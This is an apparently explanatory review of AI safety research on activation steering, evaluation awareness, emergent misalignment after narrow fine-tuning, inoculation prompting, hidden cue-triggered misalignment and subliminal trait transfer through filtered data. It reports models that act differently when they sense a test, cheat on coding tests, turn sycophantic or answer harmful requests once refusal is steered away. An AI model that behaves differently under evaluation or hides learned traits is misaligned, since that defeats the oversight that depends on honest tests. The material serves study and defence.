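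Weaker refusal is a serious possibility because it could by itself produce the kind of misbehaviour that appeared. In a separate set of automated audits, steering mainly made Claude Sonnet 4.5 comply with harmful instructions and go along with leading scenarios, but did not make it pursue harmful goals unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, similarly reports that steering against vectors for test awareness and related concepts increased cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation.

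Other evidence supports a role for awareness. In an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, four of the SAE features weakly predicted which unsteered responses would be misaligned, even among responses that did not mention testing. Results also varied by scenario. In one set about financial crimes, the unsteered model mentioned testing only 10% of the time, and steering caused no misbehaviour. This fits the awareness hypothesis, but it could also mean that the scenarios gave the model little reason to misbehave. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* similarly concludes that the steering results are consistent with the hypothesis but leave questions about causation.

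The format of a prompt is another likely confound. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) asked six small models to classify prompts as tests or real use and explain their answers. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the explanations relied on formatting or on details that looked artificial. The share fell to about 60% in the largest models, which had 12 to 14 billion parameters.

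In one of their datasets, school mathematics problems stood for tests and real chat logs stood for deployment, so format correlated directly with the label, which it need not do in general. A direction computed from such data could represent multiple-choice questions or formal wording, much as Yuan and Vlachos's reasoning vector turned out to represent an answer label. Singh and Chaudhary found that rewriting the prompts changed how the models classified them in 48% of cases on average, steering did so in 27%, and the two combined in 71%. They did not measure whether the models' behavior also changed.

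Several controls would help determine whether a change in conduct comes from awareness:

| Control | Result expected if awareness is responsible |
|---|---|
| Rebuild the vector from prompts balanced for format, fiction and suspicion | Conduct still changes |
| Steer on ordinary harmful requests that the model already treats as real | Refusal stays about the same |
| Change awareness by rewriting the prompt | Conduct changes as it does with steering |
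| Steer against caution or suspicion while leaving awareness intact | Conduct changes much less |
| Steer a model with a known habit that it shows only in tests | The habit disappears |

*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* uses the last of these. The researchers trained a model to write Python code with type hints (labels for the kind of data each variable holds) during evaluation but not in deployment. A steering vector made it act as if deployed, even when the prompt indicated a test. Type hints have no moral content, so weaker refusal can't explain the result. The result shows that steering can suppress evaluation awareness and change behavior that depends on it, but it doesn't show that a different vector in a different model would do so without side effects.

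*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* eliminated evaluation awareness without steering, even in capable models, by removing instructions that ask a model to reflect on its own thinking. If behavior changes in the same way after this edit as after steering, the case that awareness causes the change is stronger, because the two interventions are unlikely to share all their side effects.

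Random directions used as controls can also change the outcome. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models plan stories, a single random direction changed the measured outcome by 7 to 8 percentage points at the two highest steering strengths. The chosen direction had a much larger effect, so the main finding held, but one random direction would have been a poor baseline for no effect. Some tests also leave little room for scores to move one way. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the baseline scores were already close to zero, so steering could hardly lower them.

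### Narrow fine-tuning and broad changes in character

Emergent misalignment is a broad change in behaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a language model to write insecure code could make it behave badly in unrelated areas. Also in 2025, Chen and colleagues described persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. Together, these findings suggest that narrow training may move a model along a direction for a general trait.

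In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering could reproduce the effect. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, then gave the original and fine-tuned models the same 6,000 programming requests. At each layer, they subtracted the original model's average activation from the fine-tuned model's. They added this difference to the original model at a strength of 3 and tested the steered model on two sets of harmful requests.

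The steered model gave coherent harmful answers in all 16 categories, including disinformation and economic harm, while the original model gave almost none. Overall, the steered model gave such answers more often than the fine-tuned model, and its answers contained less irrelevant code. Steering with vectors from models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports also increased harmful answers.

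Steering at a strength of 3 adds three times the average change that fine-tuning produced, so the two results are not directly comparable. Measured misalignment did not always increase with steering strength. Beyond a certain strength, the text began to break down and the rate of coherent harmful answers fell.

The tests are also a narrow measure of character, because a model can fail them by losing its tendency to refuse, without acquiring any harmful goal or trait. Misconduct in response to harmless, open-ended questions would be stronger evidence of a broad change. Cao and colleagues cite work by Dunefsky and Cohan in which a vector for insecure code produced such misconduct, but they also cite a study by Korznikov and colleagues in which steering effects generalized less across domains.

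Another useful comparison is a vector from a model fine-tuned in the same way on secure code. Xiong and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on ordinary, useful data can weaken refusal. If the secure-code vector also increased harmful answers, part of the effect would come from fine-tuning in general rather than from the insecure examples.

Cao and colleagues found that changing a model's activations on programming requests can cause harmful answers elsewhere. They did not measure whether insecure code and other harmful behaviour occurred together in the pretraining text. Such a correlation is a plausible explanation, since a text by someone careless or malicious may contain several kinds of bad conduct. But later safety training could also link them by teaching a model to treat many kinds of harm alike, and a shared refusal mechanism would produce a similar result. The experiment therefore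 does not establish whether the link in the data is direct, indirect or absent.

### Side effects worth having

Broad effects are sometimes the purpose of an intervention. In Anthropic's 2024 study, steering with features for neutrality and for considering several perspectives lowered bias scores in all nine categories of one benchmark. Reducing age bias is a benefit even if the developer was targeting only disability bias. The neutrality feature may have slightly reduced accuracy on the same questions, while the several-perspectives feature preserved it. In the SteeringSafety tests, one method that reduced hallucination in Llama also improved some social behaviours.

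A selectivity score counts beneficial changes outside the intervention's target as side effects. Developers can avoid this by deciding in advance which changes they want, which they would accept and which would make the intervention unusable. If they decide after seeing the results, they may be tempted to call every improvement intended generalization and every loss acceptable.

An intervention can be useful without being perfectly selective. PartialOR kept plain refusals largely intact, so it may be adequate for a tool that only trusted employees can use. Its loss of robustness would be much harder to accept in a public chatbot. Reasoning was stable across the SteeringSafety tests, so the side effects are not general damage to the model.

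Computing the vector partly from examples of the behaviour to be protected sometimes helps preserve that behaviour. In a preliminary test, Xiong and colleagues computed their compliance vector from a mixture of harmless and harmful requests. This reduced the loss of safety, with and without jailbreaks, while preserving the benefit on harmless requests. Goyal and Daumé added refusals of harmful requests to their training examples, but robustness still fell, and the results were similar to those without the added refusals.

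### What a safety claim should report

A claim that steering has made a model safer, or preserved its safety, should include the following information:

1. The exact intervention, including the examples used to find the direction, the layer, the strength and the tokens at which it applies. Changing any of these calls for new tests.

2. The target score before and after steering, in percentage points. Relative changes and shares of the remaining gap can make small effects look large.

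3. Each side effect separately, with its direction. For refusal, this means at least three figures: answers to harmless requests, answers to plain harmful requests, and answers to harmful requests under jailbreaks that the researchers did not use for tuning.

4. Results for several random directions of the same length and for a written instruction with the same aim.

5. The evidence that the named concept caused the change. A claim about evaluation awareness, for example, should report what the vector does to suspicion and ordinary refusal.

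6. The models and conditions tested. The political effects of hallucination steering reversed between two models, so a result in one is weak evidence about another.

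## Changing the training so that properties come apart

No method can tell two properties apart using only data in which they always occur together. If every dangerous request is formal and every harmless one is informal, a detector of danger and a detector of formality will classify every request the same way. Separating the two requires other information, such as examples that have one property without the other, extra labels, or something the model learned earlier.

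In theory, one example in which two correlated properties differ can be enough for a model to separate them. Suppose a and b are each −1 or +1, the target equals a, and a model predicts w₁·a + w₂·b. If a and b are equal in every training example, the prediction is always (w₁ + w₂)·a, so any weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. Adding a single noiseless example in which a and b differ also requires w₁ − w₂ = 1, so the weights must be 1 and 0.

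Noise makes it much harder to estimate w₁ and w₂ separately. If the target has noise with standard deviation σ, the error in w₁ − w₂ is about σ/√k, where k is the number of examples in which a and b differ. If only ten examples in a million are of this kind, the difference is as uncertain as it would be with those ten alone.

Weight decay causes another problem. If training minimizes the average squared error plus 0.02 times the sum of the squared weights, the best weights are as follows.

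| Share of examples in which a and b differ | Weight on a | Weight on b |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 1% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.98 | 0 |

More data with the same mix doesn't change these weights. The correlation between b and the target is spurious here, but a model trained on data with 1% exceptions still relies on b for a quarter of its prediction. A large network could also memorize a few exceptions and keep its general rule.

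### Separating factors without labels

Methods for learning disentangled representations try to give each underlying factor of the data its own internal number. Researchers had mostly tested these methods on data with independent factors. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021) trained 4,260 models on artificial images with two correlated factors.

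The models were variational autoencoders, which can generate new images from codes drawn at random and independently of one another. This independence works against separating correlated factors. If one code stood for height and another for foot length, independent draws would often produce short people with long feet, which the training data rarely include. A model matches the data better if one code changes height and foot length together. Träuble and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, a model of this kind that matches correlated data exactly must entangle the factors.

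In one set of images, object size was made to correlate with viewing angle. Higher scores in the table mean that a pair of factors was harder to separate.

| Correlation | Size and angle | Median of the uncorrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Medium | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Weak | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| None | 0.08 | 0.08 |

A model could mix size and angle and still score well overall, because it separated the other factors well. Of the 180 models trained on the strongly correlated images, even the one that scored best on a standard measure of disentanglement mixed size and angle in two of its codes.

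A small amount of supervision removed most of the entanglement. With labels for 100 images, a linear regression from the two mixed codes to the two factors cut the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17. Using 10,000 labels lowered it only slightly further, to 0.15. A hundred labels were enough because the codes already contained both factors, and the regression had only six numbers to learn. The method failed in some settings where the mixture involved other codes or where a factor, such as colour, had no natural order.

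Another remedy was to train on pairs of images that differed in a single factor, without labeling which one. This often gave perfect disentanglement scores, even though the pairs preserved the overall correlation. Each pair still showed one factor changing, if only slightly, while the other stayed fixed.

These correlations are direct because an autoencoder has to reproduce both factors. The experiments also involved only a few known factors, so the figure of 100 labels doesn't indicate how many a language model would need.

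### Correlations with an unlabelled subgroup

Balancing two labelled properties can still leave one of them correlated with an unlabelled subgroup of the other. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (Hu and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a motion sensor that has to distinguish walking from running. If two people walk and run equally often but only one of them walks briskly, brisk walking is still correlated with who is walking.

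Suppose each person records 100 walks and 100 runs, and brisk walks produce the same readings as 50 of each person's runs. If person A takes 50 brisk walks and person B takes 5, an ambiguous reading has a 50% chance of being a walk for A and a 9% chance for B. Identifying the person therefore makes a model more accurate, but the model will make mistakes if B takes up brisk walking. In this version, identity is independent of activity and helps predict it only when combined with the reading, so the correlation is strictly indirect. Hu and Chen's main image experiments also included direct correlations between the labelled attributes.

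An existing remedy trains separate representations of the two attributes and makes them independent within each labelled class, but this can erase useful information. Suppose the task is to tell even digits from odd ones, and most 8s are red while most 2s are green. Within the even class, the digit helps predict the colour. Making the representations independent can therefore remove the digit's identity, which the model needs to distinguish an 8 from a 3.

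Hu and Chen's method, CoDID, instead finds subgroups by clustering and enforces independence within each one. Repeating these two steps naively can amplify errors. If a cluster mixes 2s and 8s, enforcing independence blurs the difference between them, which makes the next clustering worse.

CoDID enforces independence by comparing real pairs of representations with pairs shuffled within a cluster. Suppose a cluster contains equal numbers of 2s and 8s, and a quarter of the 2s and three quarters of the 8s are red. Red 2s then make up 12.5% of the real pairs and 25% of the shuffled ones. CoDID learns to weight the shuffled pairs, ideally by 0.5 for red 2s and 1.5 for green 2s, so that the two sets can match without removing information about the digit from the representations. The ideal weights are reversed for 8s, and this difference helps determine how CoDID splits the cluster.

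On coloured digits whose correlations were reversed at test time, CoDID classified 85.2% correctly, compared with 79.2% for ordinary training. Enforcing independence within labelled classes scored 58.5%, so correcting at the wrong level was worse than not correcting at all. Naively repeating the clustering scored 76.5%, compared with 79.0% for clustering once and keeping the groups fixed. Across seven datasets, CoDID beat the best competing method by an average of 7.8 percentage points. It still needs labels for both attributes, so it can't find a confounding property that nobody has labelled.

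### Adding more of the unwanted property

Developers often filter toxic text out of a language model's training data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that keeping some of it can make toxicity easier to remove later. They define the entanglement of feature i as

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ·vⱼ|

where each v is a direction of length 1. A feature at right angles to all the others scores 0, and one that shares a direction with another scores 1. The directions in their experiment come from probe weights, so the measure does not directly show how far a steering push would spread.

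In a toy experiment, they trained small transformers on sequences from three repeating patterns with four states each. This gave 12 features in a four-dimensional space, where the average entanglement must be at least

√((12 − 4) / (11 × 4)) = 0.43

When one pattern was rare, its features were more entangled than the rest. As the researchers added examples of it, its entanglement fell towards about 0.8, the average for the others. This fits the superposition account, because confusing a rare feature with a common one adds little to the average training error. The experiment varied only how often a feature occurred, not its correlation with any other feature.

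The researchers then pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. They gave every version the same amount of text from C4, a filtered web collection, and varied how much text they added from the forum 4chan, from none to 25% of the data. Probes for toxicity were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the 25% model than in the one without 4chan text, and more of the 25% model's components detected toxicity especially well.

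The next table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% toxic text. The researchers steered both against toxicity at three strengths. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, and higher prediction error on ordinary text means more damage to general ability.

| Training data | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
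| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Weak steering of the toxic-trained model did slightly better than medium steering of the clean model on RealToxicityPrompts, and much better on ToxiGen, with less damage. However, the toxic-trained model is more toxic before steering, and strong steering harmed its general ability more than the clean model's. When toxic text made up more than 10% of the training data, toxicity after steering rose again. Under strong steering, 38.5% of automated jailbreak attacks succeeded against the toxic-trained model, compared with 46% against the clean model, but a gap that size on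 200 prompts could be chance.

The improvement might not come from reduced entanglement, which Li and colleagues measured only in the toy transformers. The 4chan text also added its own slang and topics, and the models trained with it saw more text in total. Toxicity correlates directly with the next token, so these results provide little evidence about properties that correlate only indirectly with a model's target.

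### Routing a property to one place

Filtering also depends on finding every relevant example. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, keep the examples but control which parts of the network learn from them. The network processes each input as usual. When training computes how to adjust the weights, a mask blocks the adjustments outside a chosen region:

output = mask × activation + (1 − mask) × (activation treated as a constant)

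After training, the developer can delete that region.

In a test on handwritten digits, the researchers routed 0–4 to one half of an autoencoder's 32 internal numbers and 5–9 to the other. They also penalized large activations to encourage each half to specialize. A separate decoder given only the second half could reconstruct 5–9 but produced nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4. An ordinary autoencoder trained on only one group, however, still encoded the other well enough to reconstruct it, so a model may be able to represent examples that were left out of its training.

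Routing can also capture examples that nobody labelled. In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed learning about the word "California" to a single dimension, and "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that dimension. They call this absorption. Absorption explains how routing can work better than filtering when labels are incomplete, as it did when they removed knowledge of forests from a small model trained on children's stories. But deleting the region may also remove related knowledge that the developer wanted to keep.

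### Supplying the unwanted trait during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning data often pair a wanted trait with an unwanted one. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait, then leaves it out when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics problems whose answers were all in Spanish and all in capitals. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often in capitals. An instruction about capitals had the reverse effect.

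Spanish and capitals always appeared together in this dataset, but GPT-4.1 could already distinguish them, and the instruction identified which one the prompt accounted for. A simplified calculation shows why this helps. If the data require a shift of 1 towards Spanish and the prompt already produces a shift of p, training only has to add 1 − p, and only that shift remains when the prompt is removed.

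This predicts that prompts which bring out a trait more strongly will inoculate against it better. In four of five cases, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between how strongly a prompt brought out a trait and how well it inoculated against it. In the fifth, no prompt made the model cheat on coding tests before training, yet some prompts still reduced the cheating it learned, so the calculation can't be the whole explanation.

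Wichers and colleagues also tested a spurious correlation. In their training data, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience always had high ratings and the others always had low ones. An instruction to give higher ratings to reviews that mention ambience recovered most of the accuracy lost when the correlation was reversed. The method can be sensitive to wording. In a test of sycophancy, one instruction told the model to behave as if the user's solution was correct, and replacing "behave" with "respond" made the instruction much less effective. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that the method rarely teaches a model to correct a user's false claim.

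Other methods act on the model's internals. Preventative steering adds a vector for the unwanted trait during training and removes it afterwards. Concept ablation fine-tuning does the opposite, projecting the trait's directions out of the activations so that training can't reduce the error through them. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, compared these methods with their own, which works as follows:

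1. Train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, on examples of the unwanted trait alone.
2. Freeze this adapter and attach it while a second adapter learns from data with both traits.
3. Discard the first adapter and keep the second.

Unlike a prompt, an adapter can supply an ability the model doesn't yet have. In one test, the training answers were in French, written in a cipher the model could not produce when asked. Inoculation prompting failed to stop the model from learning the cipher, but with the adapters it learned French without reliably learning the cipher. A random adapter of the same size had almost no effect, so the effect depends on the trait the adapter supplies.

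Across nine tests, the adapter methods gave the best average trade-offs between suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one. Concept ablation did worse, and penalizing changes to the model's answers on neutral prompts did worst, though the margins of error were wide. The basic adapter suppressed unwanted traits most strongly but kept less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did.

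### Traits that survive behind a cue

A model may still have a trait that no longer appears in ordinary tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested common remedies for emergent misalignment, the broad misconduct that can follow narrow fine-tuning. They asked each model ordinary questions, then versions of those questions that resembled the harmful training data. The table shows the share of GPT-4o's answers that were misaligned.

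| Training | Ordinary questions | Questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three questions about fish or the sea |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Near 0% | 0.4% |

Fish and poison always appeared together in the recipes, so they were directly correlated. The safe recipes did not break this correlation because they contained no fish, and so taught the model to be harmless when fish was absent. Safe fish recipes would have been more informative. Harmless chat has the same limitation when mixed with the insecure code, because it contains no examples of secure code in a similar format.

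An inoculation prompt can become a cue for the behavior it was meant to suppress. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the models rarely or never called themselves Hitler without an instruction, but they nearly always did with the training instruction, and some also did when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". In a different experiment, training GPT-4.1 on its own answers instead of another model's reduced the misalignment that the original inoculation prompt triggered from 21.6% to 11.6%.

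In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) show that any fixed prompt can have a similar effect. A model may learn both traits only for conversations that contain the prompt, so removing it suppresses the wanted trait too. In some of their seven experiments, even irrelevant prompts suppressed traits. For example, a chess player's persona in the training prompt partly suppressed emergent misalignment in a model trained on bad medical advice. Rewording the inoculation prompt thousands of ways restored much of the wanted trait, but usually brought back some of the unwanted one. Riché and Warncke point out that part of the apparent benefit of inoculation may therefore come from the difference between training and test prompts.

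Some of the benefit depends on the prompt's meaning. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models, and that prompts describing the trait worked better than placebo prompts. Inoculation adapters may leave fewer cues because they are removed after training. Riché and colleagues found no new triggers with the basic version in three tests, but a version that preserved more of the wanted trait created some.

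### Traits that pass through filtered data

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data with no visible connection to it. In the standard experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls and have it write sequences of numbers. They remove anything that refers to owls, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest, and the student starts to prefer owls. Filtering by meaning fails here because a reader would find nothing in the numbers to remove.

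The owl preference is correlated with the numbers because the instruction changes which numbers the teacher is likely to write. This correlation is direct for the student, which is trained to predict the next number, but it exists only in text from that teacher.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reviews two earlier explanations and proposes a third. Zur and colleagues suggested that some tokens are linked inside the model, so that making a certain number more likely also makes "owl" more likely. Schrodi and colleagues then found that a student model still picked up the trait when trained only on tokens without such links. They traced the signal to divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. This shows where the signal is, but not how a few altered numbers produce a preference.

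Blank and colleagues propose that the teacher's instruction acts like a steering vector. The vector changes the teacher's answers about animals and also changes its numbers in ways that mean nothing to a reader. A student with the same starting weights can predict those numbers better by learning a similar vector, which also changes the student's answers about animals.

They tested this in both the teacher and the student. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the transfer. Steering a teacher with the vector, without any instruction, produced numbers that passed on the trait. In the student, undoing the change along its learned vector removed more than half of the new preference. Across 16 animals, the preferences that steering could produce tended to be the ones that transferred, with a correlation of 0.75 in Qwen2.5-7B.

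The vector explanation is compatible with divergence tokens, which could be where the vector affects the text. This explanation doesn't account for the whole effect, since steering with the student's vector did not fully reproduce the preference. In the language models Blank and colleagues tested, the trait transferred only when they trained a small adapter rather than updating all the weights, and only with an optimizer that scales the update for each weight separately.

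Subliminal learning works mainly when teacher and student start from the same model. Qwen's vector for a trait made numbers written by a Qwen teacher easier to predict, but OLMo's vector for the same trait made them harder for OLMo to predict. A developer who trains on generated text can therefore reduce the risk by using a teacher from a different model family. If that isn't possible, the developer can check whether fine-tuning has shifted the student's activations along vectors for particular traits, but this detects only the traits the developer tests for.
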